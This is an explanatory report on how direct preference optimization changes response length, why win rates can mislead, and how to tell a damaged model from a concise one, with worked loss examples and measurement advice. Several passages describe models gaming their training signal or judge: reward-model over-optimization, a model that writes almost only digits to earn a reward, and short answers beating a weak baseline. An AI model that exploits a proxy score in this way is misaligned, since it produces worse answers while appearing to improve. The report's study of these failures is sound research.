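# Very short responses after DPO: how to tell a damaged model from a concise one

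## DPO, win rates and response length: the basics

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers so that it favours the better answer in each pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The older method first trains a separate reward model to score answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

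DPO usually makes answers longer. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that models trained with it wrote answers about twice as long, on average, as those in the training data. But sometimes the answers shrink to a few words, and the model still wins most of its comparisons against a baseline. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, reported such a case for SimPO, a variant of DPO, whose answers averaged under 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) and won about 79% of the time. You can't tell from the win rate alone whether such a model has learned to be concise or is damaged.

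### Tokens, fine-tuning and preference pairs

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). This product is tiny for an answer of hundreds of tokens, so practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

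An answer ends when the model produces the end token. *Cliff* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, points out that the probability of this token at each position controls how long answers are, which is true of any model that ends its answers this way. If the probability were the same at every position, answers would average 100 tokens at 1% and 20 tokens at 5%. A change that is hard to notice at a single position can therefore cut answers to a fifth of their length.

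Before DPO, the developer does supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means collecting prompts with good answers and training the model to predict those answers token by token. The resulting SFT model can follow instructions but has not yet been trained on comparisons between better and worse replies.

Preference pairs supply that comparison. In the standard recipe, the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and a person picks one, which is called the chosen response. The other is called the rejected response. Developers often reuse public pairs instead of making their own. For their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 conversations released by the AI company Anthropic, each ending in two responses and a label marking the preferred one. There was no ready-made SFT model for this task, so they made one by fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone.

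DPO then starts from two copies of the SFT model. Training updates one copy and leaves the other frozen. DPO measures how far the trained model has moved from the frozen copy, which is called the reference model.

### The DPO loss, with one pair worked by hand

The loss is the number that training tries to make small. For a single pair it is

$$
L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)
$$

and training averages it over all pairs. The loss depends on two scores, $r_w$ for the chosen response and $r_l$ for the rejected one:

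$$
r_w = \beta\,[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)]
$$

$$
r_l = \beta\,[\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)]
$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response (w for "winning") and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one. The term $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same answer. The difference between their logarithms, in square brackets above, equals the logarithm of their quotient and is called the log-ratio. It is positive if the answer has become likelier since training began and negative if it has become less likely. (It is also a sum over the answer's tokens, which is how length gets into the loss.)

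The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly DPO keeps the trained model close to the reference model. A response's log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$ is its implicit reward ($r_w$ or $r_l$), the score that DPO in effect assigns to it. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts the gap between the two rewards into the model's probability that the chosen response would win.

Take an invented pair, with $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, and natural logarithms:

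| | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, trained model | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −38 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −30 | −35 | −5 | −0.5 |

The gap between the rewards is 0.7. Since σ(0.7) is about 0.668, the loss is −log 0.668, or about 0.403. At the start of training the two models were identical, so both log-ratios were zero and the loss was −log 0.5, or about 0.693. Training has therefore made progress on this pair. The rejected answer is still about 20 times as likely as the chosen one, because the DPO loss depends only on how far the balance between them has shifted from the reference model.

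If the trained model's values are instead −43 for the chosen response and −40 for the rejected one, the log-ratios become −3 and −10, the gap is again 0.7, and the loss is again 0.403. But the chosen response is now about 20 times less likely than it was before training. Both responses have lost probability, and because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, some others must have gained it. This pair's loss doesn't depend on what those other responses are, so they could be better ones or two-word ones. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists this effect, called likelihood displacement, among the failure modes of preference training.

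Rafailov and colleagues used a larger $\beta$ of 0.5 for summarization. With that value, the log-ratios in the table give a gap of 3.5 and a loss of only 0.030, so a small move away from the reference model brings the loss close to zero. With a small $\beta$, the model has to move further from the reference model to reach the same loss.

The DPO formula has no term for completeness or correctness. In this stage, the model learns about quality only from which answer is labeled "chosen".

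### What a win rate counts

A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's answer. None of the prompts were used in training.

The meaning of a win rate depends on which answers the researchers chose for comparison. Rafailov and colleagues compared their summaries with reference summaries from the test data, and their dialogue answers with the chosen responses in the test data. Lu and colleagues used the same kinds of data but compared each model with the SFT model it started from. A 70% win rate against a weak SFT model doesn't mean the same thing as 70% against answers that people had already preferred. The number of prompts also affects how precise a win rate is. Lu and colleagues and Park and colleagues both tested on 256 prompts, which gives a measured win rate of 60% a sampling error of about six points either way.

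The judge in these papers was GPT-4, then a leading model. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues asked it to compare two responses in one sentence and then output "A" or "B" for the more helpful one. They shuffled the order of the responses. This format has no option for "both are bad", and a narrow win counts as much as a wide one.

They also checked GPT-4's judgments against those of human raters, which many people who use win rates don't do. The check covered summaries from DPO and from PPO, a reinforcement-learning method. On the comparisons that involved DPO, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 67% to 70% of the time, depending on its instructions, and the human raters agreed with each other 65% of the time. This is decent support for using GPT-4 in place of human raters.

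But the same check showed how much the judge's instructions matter. When the prompt asked only for the better summary of the important points, GPT-4 gave DPO a win rate of 47% against PPO. When it also asked for concision, the win rate was 54%, and human raters gave 58%. The summaries came from the same models in all three comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues had added the request for concision because GPT-4, without it, chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

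A win rate is a proxy for quality. It estimates how often one judge, under one set of instructions, picks this model's responses over those of one baseline, which is usually related to quality.

### Over-optimization, overfitting and corruption

Over-optimization, a well-known failure of proxies, is training past the point where a better score on the training objective still means better answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's labels, optimized answers against the proxy, and tracked the gold score. Typically, the proxy score keeps climbing while the gold score rises, peaks and then falls.

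DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it wasn't obvious that over-optimization would occur there too. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues asked whether a slight drop in their win rates late in training was an example of it, but left the question open. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimization consistently in DPO and two related methods, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Those are small models, and the paper leaves larger ones to later work.

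Overfitting is a separate problem, in which a model learns its training pairs at the expense of new prompts. DPO is prone to it because the loss on a pair never reaches zero, so training can always lower it further by widening an already wide gap between the two responses. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO enforces its tie to the reference model only at the ideal solution, not during the training that leads there.

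Overfitting usually shows up as a loss that falls on the training pairs but rises on held-out pairs. An over-optimized model may not show this pattern. If the labels favour short answers throughout the data, the held-out pairs share that bias, and the loss on them may not rise even as the answers get worse.

"Corruption" is a looser word that people use for two things, which need not occur together. One is a faulty training signal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning case in which the training signal highly rewarded bare final answers. Average response length fell from 510.7 to 45.7 tokens within 58 steps, and accuracy dropped across reasoning benchmarks.

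"Corrupted" can also mean that a model's outputs are damaged, whatever the cause. Lu and colleagues ran DPO on ordinary preference data with untampered labels, keeping only the pairs in which the chosen response was the shorter one. The model averaged 40.59 over five benchmarks, compared with 49.69 before any DPO and 51.97 after training on the full data. Damaged outputs are not always short. Rafailov and colleagues show that a cruder training method, which raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without DPO's weighting, produces summaries that repeat the word "when" over and over. Writers who call a model "corrupted" should say which meaning they intend.

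### Length collapse and verbosity

Verbosity is added length without a matching gain in quality. In this report, length collapse means that responses become far shorter than both the SFT model's responses and the chosen responses, and leave out needed content. Shortness alone doesn't count as collapse, since "Paris" is a complete answer to a question about the capital of France. "Use vinegar" leaves out needed content if the user asked for step-by-step instructions for descaling a kettle.

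The term "length collapse" is not established in the DPO literature. Lu and colleagues call their very short answers "over-simplified" and use "collapse" to describe what happened to the model trained only on pairs with shorter chosen responses. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) is an exception, with a section headed "length collapse". There, DPO on 240 pairs reduced the median output to 75 characters, although the prompt asked for about 300. The paper attributes the drop to the judge that labelled the pairs, because it tended to favour the shorter answer.

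The term "response length collapse" is more common in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers during training and receives a score for them. Le, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under 1 Billion*, use it both for answers as short as 10 tokens and for answers that run until they reach the length limit. In their short-answer case, one of the rewards was for including a whole number, and the model drifted towards writing almost only digits, which earned that reward but made its answers less accurate.

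*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a run in which mean response length fell from 808 tokens to about one token within 40 training steps, with scores below the baseline. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports a more gradual decline to nearly zero. These cases show what a collapse looks like, but not how often DPO causes one, because standard DPO, unlike these runs, trains on a fixed set of preference pairs.

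Reinforcement learning research also has a test similar to the definition above. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) counts a training run as collapsed only if the mean number of reasoning tokens falls below a threshold and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. The threshold depends on the task, and for one set of maths problems it is 500 tokens. A 500-token threshold would be useless for Anthropic's dialogue data, where the average chosen response has 79.6 tokens by Park and colleagues' count. The cut-off for each task has to be based on its SFT model and chosen responses.

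## Why DPO changes response length

The DPO loss has no term for length, yet training with it usually changes how long answers are. One reason is that DPO adds up a score for every token, so the number of tokens in each response affects the loss. Another is that the chosen responses in the training pairs may tend to be longer or shorter than the rejected ones. Researchers disagree about which of these matters more. The answer determines whether to change the loss or the training pairs.

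### The implicit reward as a sum over tokens

An answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the implicit reward is

$$
r(x, y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}
$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. Each token adds one term, which can be positive or negative.

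The margin, written $\Delta$, is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's. Let $T_w$ and $T_l$ be the two token counts, and $m_w$ and $m_l$ the average log-ratio per token in each response. Then

$$
\Delta = \beta\,(T_w m_w - T_l m_l)
$$

Some algebra separates out the effect of unequal lengths. With $\bar{T}$ for the average of the two token counts,

$$
\Delta = \beta\left[\bar{T}\,(m_w - m_l) + \frac{T_w - T_l}{2}\,(m_w + m_l)\right]
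$$

The term with $m_w - m_l$ compares the responses per token, and it is the only term left when they have the same length. The term with $T_w - T_l$ gives the effect of the length difference, and a longer chosen response can raise or lower the margin depending on the sign of $m_w + m_l$.

Length also affects the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model. For one pair,

$$
\nabla L = -\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t})\right]
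$$

The notation leaves out the conditioning on the prompt and earlier tokens. The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is the pair's weight. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin is zero, and it shrinks as the margin grows. The sums contain one upward push for each chosen token and one downward push for each rejected token.

DPO gives all of these pushes the same weight. In *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026) distinguish a response's token length from its "feedback length", the number of units in which the preference model evaluates it. In standard DPO the feedback length is always one, so a 400-token answer gets a single judgment that applies equally to its useful sentences and its padding.

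DPO changes the length of new answers by changing the probability of the end token. When training makes an ordinary token more likely at some position, it makes every alternative there slightly less likely, including the end token. Training on a chosen response of 200 tokens, counting the end token, therefore makes stopping less likely at 199 positions and more likely at one. Training on a rejected response makes its ordinary tokens less likely, but most of the freed probability goes to other tokens that were already likely at that position, which rarely include the end token in the middle of a sentence.

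### Whether long chosen responses get inflated rewards

Lu and colleagues argue that DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen response is much longer than the rejected one, because the reward is a sum over tokens, and underestimates it when the chosen response is shorter. They also argue that the overestimated pairs contribute more to the gradient, so the model learns from long, plausible answers and neglects short, sound ones. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a paper on updating a model's factual knowledge, also assumes that longer responses have larger sums.

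But more terms make a larger sum only if the terms are positive on average. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this, with $\beta = 0.1$ and response lengths of 200 and 100 tokens:

| Average log-ratio per token | Margin, chosen 200 and rejected 100 tokens | Margin, chosen 100 and rejected 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen +0.03, rejected +0.01 | 0.1 × (6 − 1) = 0.5 | 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 0.1 |
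| Chosen −0.01, rejected −0.03 | 0.1 × (−2 + 3) = 0.1 | 0.1 × (−1 + 6) = 0.5 |
| Chosen +0.01, rejected −0.01 | 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3 | 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3 |

In every row, the chosen response's log-ratio is 0.02 per token higher than the rejected response's, so the margin would always be 0.3 if both responses had 150 tokens. When both log-ratios are positive, the margin is larger if the chosen response is the longer one, as Lu and colleagues say. When both are negative, the margin is smaller in that case, and when they are equal in size but opposite in sign, it doesn't matter which response is longer. The negative case matters in practice because likelihood displacement produces it when the rejected responses lose even more probability than the chosen ones.

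The claim that a larger reward produces a larger gradient is also doubtful. Under the gradient formula that Lu and colleagues give, a pair with a margin of 0.1 has a weight of 0.475, and a pair with a margin of 0.5 has a weight of 0.378, so an inflated reward reduces a pair's weight.

What does favour long chosen responses is the number of gradient terms. As a crude measure of the upward push, multiply the weight by the number of chosen tokens. With positive log-ratios, this gives about 76 for the long chosen response and 48 for the short one. With negative log-ratios, it gives 95 and 38. So the long chosen response gets the stronger push whichever sign the log-ratios have. (This count assumes that the gradients of individual tokens are similar in size and don't cancel, which is unlikely to be quite true.)

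The advantage may not last. If the positive log-ratios in the first row grow tenfold, the margins become 5 and 1, and the weights fall to 0.007 and 0.27. By the same rough count, the pair with the short chosen response now supplies about 20 times as much upward push as the other pair, whose margin is so large that DPO gives it almost no weight.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, plotted the DPO loss of 1,000 randomly sampled pairs against the length difference between the responses. Pairs with a longer chosen response had a larger loss, and therefore a smaller margin. This matches the negative row of the table and is the opposite of what Lu and colleagues' account predicts. Shao and colleagues still conclude that DPO favours verbosity, because pairs with a high loss influence training more. One plot doesn't establish the sign for other models and datasets,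 but it does show that DPO doesn't always produce the supposed overestimate, and that answers can grow longer without it.

The same paper gives a reason to treat the table as a simplification. Shao and colleagues measured the KL divergence at each position between three open models (Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral-NeMo) and their DPO-trained versions. KL divergence here is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, averaged over the tokens that one of them would produce at that position. It was largest at the start of the answer and then declined. If log-ratios fade in the same way, the second hundred tokens add less to the sum than the first hundred, and doubling the length does not double the reward.

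### Suppressing a long rejected response

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, also locate the problem in the loss, but by a different argument. They ask how strongly the loss responds to a change in the probability of each whole response, and find that the ratio of the two sensitivities is

$$
\left|\frac{\partial L / \partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\partial L / \partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}
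$$

The DPO loss is more sensitive to the less probable response, which is usually the longer one because its probability is a product of more factors below one. By this reasoning, if the longer response is the chosen one, DPO mainly makes it more likely, and answers get longer. If the longer response is the rejected one, DPO mainly makes it less likely. This doesn't by itself make the short chosen response likely, so short answers don't get the same encouragement as long ones.

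The ratio is correct, but it has little bearing on training, which adjusts the model's parameters rather than the probabilities of whole responses. Suppose every token has a probability of 0.5. A 100-token response is then about $10^{30}$ times as probable as a 200-token one, and the formula gives an imbalance of the same size. But a change in the parameters moves a response's probability in proportion to its current value, which cancels the imbalance exactly, so both sums have the same weight in the gradient with respect to the parameters.

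The point about suppression doesn't depend on the ratio. One pair in the table has a 100-token chosen response, a 200-token rejected response and negative log-ratios. Its margin is 0.5 and its loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.474, so it has improved by the training objective. The rejected response has become about 400 times less likely, but the chosen one is also only 37% as likely as before training. As with the invented pair in the previous section, the loss doesn't determine which other answers have gained probability.

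How DPO treats long rejected responses seems to affect answer length as much as how it treats long chosen ones. Liu and colleagues' method, LD-DPO, gives less weight to the tokens in the longer response that go past the length of the shorter one. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured its answers on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions. Compared with standard DPO, applying the correction only to chosen responses shortened the answers by 41 tokens, and applying it only to rejected responses shortened them by 42. These results fit poorly with their explanation that the push towards long chosen responses is the main cause of verbosity.

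### Lengths measured on dialogue data

Park and colleagues tested how closely a trained model's response lengths follow those in its training data. They used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and Anthropic's helpful and harmless (HH) dialogue data. Chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, with medians of 57 and 51. The difference in averages is about 5%, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 74 tokens. In their other dataset, summaries of Reddit posts, chosen summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2.

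The models trained with DPO nonetheless wrote answers about twice as long on average, many of them well outside the usual range of lengths in the data. This is the best reason to suspect the objective, but it isn't proof, because a preference pair shows only which response is better and doesn't specify a target length. If longer answers win slightly more often, DPO can favour length, and nothing in the loss limits the increase to 3.9 tokens.

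Park and colleagues trained models with $\beta$ at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 and sampled 256 answers from each. The smaller the $\beta$, the longer the answers were. We would expect this if the models were learning to favour length, since a smaller $\beta$ lets the trained model move further from the reference model.

But a model can move further from the reference model without writing longer answers. Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between answer length and KL divergence from the reference model. When they added a length penalty, models with a smaller $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of the unpenalized model with $\beta = 0.5$, although they had moved further from the reference model. A small $\beta$ allows a large change, and the data and the loss together determine whether length changes.

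Park and colleagues also found little or no correlation between the implicit reward and length on the human-labelled responses. This counts against the idea that summing over tokens automatically favours long responses. On answers written by the trained models, however, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward. They read this as a sign that the reward goes wrong outside the training data.

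Some of that correlation follows from how the log-ratio is calculated. When the trained model picks a token itself, the token's log-ratio is on average equal to the KL divergence at that position, which can't be negative. The sum therefore tends to rise as the model writes, whether or not the extra text is useful. *LaSeR* (2025) shows the same rise in a model trained by reinforcement learning, not DPO, where the summed log-ratio increased with the number of tokens in all 32 attempts at one competition maths problem. A high implicit reward on a model's own long answers is therefore weak evidence that DPO taught it to prefer them.

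### Bias in the data and bias in the objective

The preference data have a length bias if length helps predict which response was chosen. The objective has one if the loss would change response length even on pairs where length doesn't predict the choice. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the pairs fixed and changing the loss.

Lu and colleagues equalized the token counts with SamPO, a variant of DPO that draws the same number of tokens at random from both responses and adds up only those. They trained Tulu2-13B-SFT, a 13-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, a public set of about 60,000 preference pairs. Its answers averaged 262 tokens before this training, 372 after DPO and 339 after SamPO. Equalizing the counts thus removed 33 of the 110 added tokens, or 30%, whereas it should have removed most of them if unequal token counts were the main cause of verbosity.

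A newer test was less favourable to SamPO. In *BA-DPO* (2026), DPO on the MultiPref preference data made a 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers 96 tokens longer than the reference model's, and an 8-billion-parameter model's answers 68 tokens longer. SamPO made the increase 38% larger for the small model and 7% larger for the large one. This is hard to explain if unequal token counts are the main cause, but easier if the pairs favour longer answers, because sampling tokens leaves that preference in place.

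Another way to change the loss is to divide each response's summed log-ratio by its length. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, uses this average with $\beta = 5$, on the grounds that a summed reward partly reflects length. In the worked example, every margin becomes 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, whichever response is longer. Averaging removes length from the margin calculation, but the model can still learn to write more if the longer response usually wins in the training pairs, because length still predicts which response is preferred.

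An explicit length penalty like the one Park and colleagues proposed limits length better, and in the BA-DPO experiments it removed 77% to 89% of the length increase from DPO. But a strong enough penalty shortens answers whatever made them long, so its success doesn't identify the cause. It may not even show that the bias is gone. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 published works on removing biases from preference learning and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere or overcorrecting. In their own experiment, which used reinforcement learning and not DPO, a length penalty shortened answers as intended but made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

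Recent work on preference pairs points more clearly to the data as a cause. In the HH data the length difference was a few tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, describes far larger differences in its preference data before filtering. In a fifth of the pairs labelled by a GPT judge, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. In a fifth of the pairs built by a rule of thumb about which model writes better answers, it was at least 564 tokens longer. With the log-ratios from the first two rows of the worked example, a difference of 538 tokens would raise the margin by about 1.1 if the log-ratios are positive and lower it by the same amount if they are negative.

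Which models write the responses also matters. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studies pairs in which one model supplies the chosen response and another the rejected one. Length gave DPO a trivial shortcut for telling the responses apart when the two models came from the Qwen or Gemma families, but not when they came from the Olmo 2 family. This difference is present in the responses before training starts. The loss still has some influence, since the paper reports that a length-normalized loss alleviates the problem.

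Shao and colleagues also report that how developers build the pairs affects response length. They had each model write five answers to each prompt, then used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. Models trained on these pairs tended to be more verbose than models trained on the original UltraFeedback responses. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher.

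Longer responses sometimes win because they are better, so not every such win is due to length bias. During training, *BA-DPO* estimates the strength of this bias at between 0.69 and 0.81. Counting every win by the longer response as bias would give 0.99.

The effect of DPO on length may also depend on the starting model and the test prompts. When Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback, its average answer on AlpacaEval 2 only went from 421 to 422 tokens. They suggest that the model's extensive earlier training had made its length stable. But Liu and colleagues trained the same model on the same dataset, and its average AlpacaEval 2 answer grew from 326 to 393 tokens, so the starting model can't be the whole explanation. They also trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct, whose answers grew from 373 to 437 tokens on AlpacaEval 2 but shrank from 359 to 321 on MT-Bench, a benchmark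 of 80 questions.

The preference pairs seem to matter more than the token sum, at least for whether responses get longer or shorter. The evidence is uneven, because the clearest comparison of losses, in *BA-DPO*, covers one dataset and two model sizes. If the pairs do matter more, pairs that favour short answers should make answers shorter under the same loss. This happened in the speech experiment with 240 pairs, where the judge that labelled the pairs tended to prefer the shorter response.

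## Measuring length and reading it beside win rate

The prompt in the speech experiment specified a length, but most prompts don't. To judge the length of a model's answers when the prompt doesn't specify one, you need to compare them with the SFT model's answers, the chosen responses, and the baseline's answers in the win-rate test.

### The measuring procedure

All the models should answer the same held-out prompts, and each prompt should have a chosen response. If the prompts differ, you can get even the direction of a change wrong. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports lengths for Llama-3-8B models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical queries. The SFT model averaged 1,254 tokens and the DPO model averaged 921, so DPO shortened the answers by 27%. The chosen responses in one of the paper's training sets averaged only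 269 tokens, so comparing the DPO model's Arena-Hard answers with them would wrongly suggest that DPO had more than tripled the length.

The decoding settings should also stay the same. The main ones are the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is (at 0 the model always picks the most likely one), and the cap, the maximum number of tokens the model may write. Huang and colleagues used caps of 1,024 tokens on MT-Bench, 2,048 on Arena-Hard and 4,096 on AlpacaEval. With these caps, a model that never stops would average four times as many tokens on AlpacaEval as on MT-Bench.

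A length comparison should use the same tokenizer for every text, exclude the prompt and any padding, and state the unit. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) gives 1,899 as the average length of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers on AlpacaEval 2, without naming a unit. Lu and colleagues give 421 tokens for the same model and benchmark. The first figure is 4.5 times the second, so it is almost certainly in characters. Someone who took both for tokens would wrongly conclude that the answers had become much shorter.

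Token counts aren't comparable between models with different tokenizers, so it's better to compare characters. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted the language model Qwen3.8-27B into one whose tokens are single bytes. An ordinary token of English text averages 4.35 bytes by their count, so 1,000 tokens from the converted model contain about as much text as 230 from the original.

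It helps to report the median and some percentiles (the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th, for instance) as well as the mean. The chosen responses in the HH dialogue data have a mean of 79.6 tokens but a median of 57, because a minority of long answers pulls the mean up. A model's mean length can also be normal even if its individual answers are unusually short or long. If half of a model's answers had 5 tokens and the other half 155, the mean would be 80, almost the same as for the chosen responses.

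Then work out three shares:

- empty answers
- answers under a few tokens, with a threshold that you set before looking at the results
- answers that reached the cap

The same measurements are needed for the SFT model's answers and, apart from the cap, for the chosen responses. Some prompts are best answered in one word, so 4% of answers under five tokens is not a concern if the chosen responses also have 4%. Dividing each answer's length by the length of the SFT model's answer to the same prompt and taking the median ratio shows whether most answers shrank or only a few did.

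The share of answers that reach the length cap matters even if you are only looking for short answers, because you can't tell how long a cut-off answer would have been, and it may lack its conclusion. Zhang and colleagues report the number of answers that reached the cap beside every benchmark score. On LongBench-v2, a test with long documents, their converted model scored 39.3% and the original 27.4% when both reasoned before answering. But the original reached its cap on 86 of the 117 questions and the converted model on 69, and Zhang and colleagues don't treat the higher score as an advantage.

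It helps to record how many comparisons the win rate covers and, if possible, to judge the answers more than once. When Huang and colleagues evaluated the same trained models three times, some Arena-Hard win rates moved by one or two points. The choice of prompts adds further error, about 2.2 points for a win rate near 50% on 500 prompts.

### Lu and colleagues' results on dialogue and summaries

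Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO and eight variants on the HH dialogues and the TL;DR Reddit summaries. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 256 prompts with the SFT model's answers. In the table, the "iterative" methods update the reference model during training, and DPO + SFT also trains the model to predict the chosen responses. SimPO scores an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens, without a reference model. The last row gives Park and colleagues' averages for the chosen responses.

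| Method | HH mean tokens | HH win rate (%) | TL;DR mean tokens | TL;DR win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 14.77 | 78.91 | 31.90 | 33.33 |
| DPO + SFT | 41.29 | 86.12 | 41.43 | 45.68 |
| SamPO | 112.95 | 82.80 | 69.52 | 65.71 |
| Iterative SamPO | 137.55 | 79.05 | 49.54 | 73.58 |
| BCO | 218.05 | 65.85 | 42.93 | 50.62 |
| TDPO | 246.28 | 52.53 | 45.60 | 47.76 |
| DPO with length penalty | 246.28 | 68.95 | 47.34 | 58.13 |
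| DPO | 250.07 | 74.49 | 53.80 | 60.98 |
| Iterative DPO | 253.99 | 53.46 | 66.65 | 73.58 |
| Chosen responses | 79.6 | – | 37.9 | – |

On HH, SimPO and Iterative SamPO have nearly the same win rate, although Iterative SamPO's answers are nine times as long. For a win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts, the sampling error is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.79 \times 0.21}{256}} \approx 0.025
$$

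or about 2.5 points. The two win rates differ by 0.14 points, which is about a third of one prompt. By win rate alone, the two models are indistinguishable.

The true error may be larger. A win rate of 79.05% is impossible with 256 comparisons, since 202 wins make 78.91% and 203 make 79.30%. Most of the other win rates in the table are impossible for the same reason. Lu and colleagues may have had to discard some of GPT-4's verdicts, and the win rates would then be based on fewer prompts.

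Length does separate the models. SimPO's responses average 19% of the length of the chosen responses, and Iterative SamPO's average 173%. Lu and colleagues read SimPO's answers and found that many left out necessary content. In one case, the preferred response was "I'll give you the links." and SimPO's was "Sure!"

Lu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 favoured the short answers because of the forced-choice format. That explains how one poor answer can beat another, but not why the short answers won four times out of five. GPT-4 didn't simply prefer brevity. In one of the two HH dialogues that Lu and colleagues analyse, it ranked SimPO's eight-word answer above DPO's much longer one, but in the other it ranked SimPO's answer last, below three that made false claims about Che Guevara.

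The baseline may matter more than the format. On HH, the four models with the shortest answers have the four highest win rates. Four of the other five averaged at least 246 tokens under a cap of 256, so most of their answers must have reached the cap or come close. If the SFT model also rambled until it hit the cap, "Sure!" may have won because it was less annoying. Checking this would require the SFT model's answer length, which Lu and colleagues don't report.

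The cap also makes the longest means in the table hard to interpret. The mean for DPO is only 5.93 tokens below the cap, so at most 3% of its answers can have had 60 tokens or fewer. Yet the two DPO answers from HH that Lu and colleagues print are shorter than that. They may be rare cases, or Lu and colleagues may have left out further text that the model wrote. Either way, we can infer little from the means near 250 about how long the answers would have been without a cap, and we can't use them to tell whether the length penalty worked.

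On TL;DR, SimPO's summaries averaged 31.90 tokens, only 16% below the chosen ones, but its win rate was 33.33%. On dialogue, a drastic shortening came with a high win rate. The judge's instructions don't explain this difference, because GPT-4 was told to value concision only for the summaries. A more likely reason is that the judge can check a summary against the post, while in a chat there is often no text that would show what is missing. One poster wrote that his dreams about a former schoolmate "aren't sexual", but SimPO's summary began "recurring sexual dreams". Lu and colleagues also found ungrammatical SimPO summaries.

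Short answers are not always a bad sign, though. DPO + SFT had the highest HH win rate, 86.12%, with answers averaging only 41.29 tokens. That is about half the mean length of the chosen responses but 72% of their median, a much smaller reduction than SimPO's. Its win rate is 7 points above SimPO's, roughly twice the sampling error of the difference. Lu and colleagues call it a strong baseline, but they print none of its HH answers, so readers can't check whether anything is missing from them. On TL;DR, DPO + SFT did no better than the SFT model.

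Lu and colleagues' tests on a larger model, Tulu2-13B-SFT, add some support for DPO + SFT. Its answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 308 tokens, compared with 372 for DPO, and the two models had practically the same average accuracy on five benchmarks (52.73 and 52.80). A model can be damaged even when its answers are a normal length. SimPO's answers averaged 336 tokens in this test, more than the SFT model's 262, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, was 29.57%, down from 40.56% for the SFT model.

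### A DPO run that made answers three times as long

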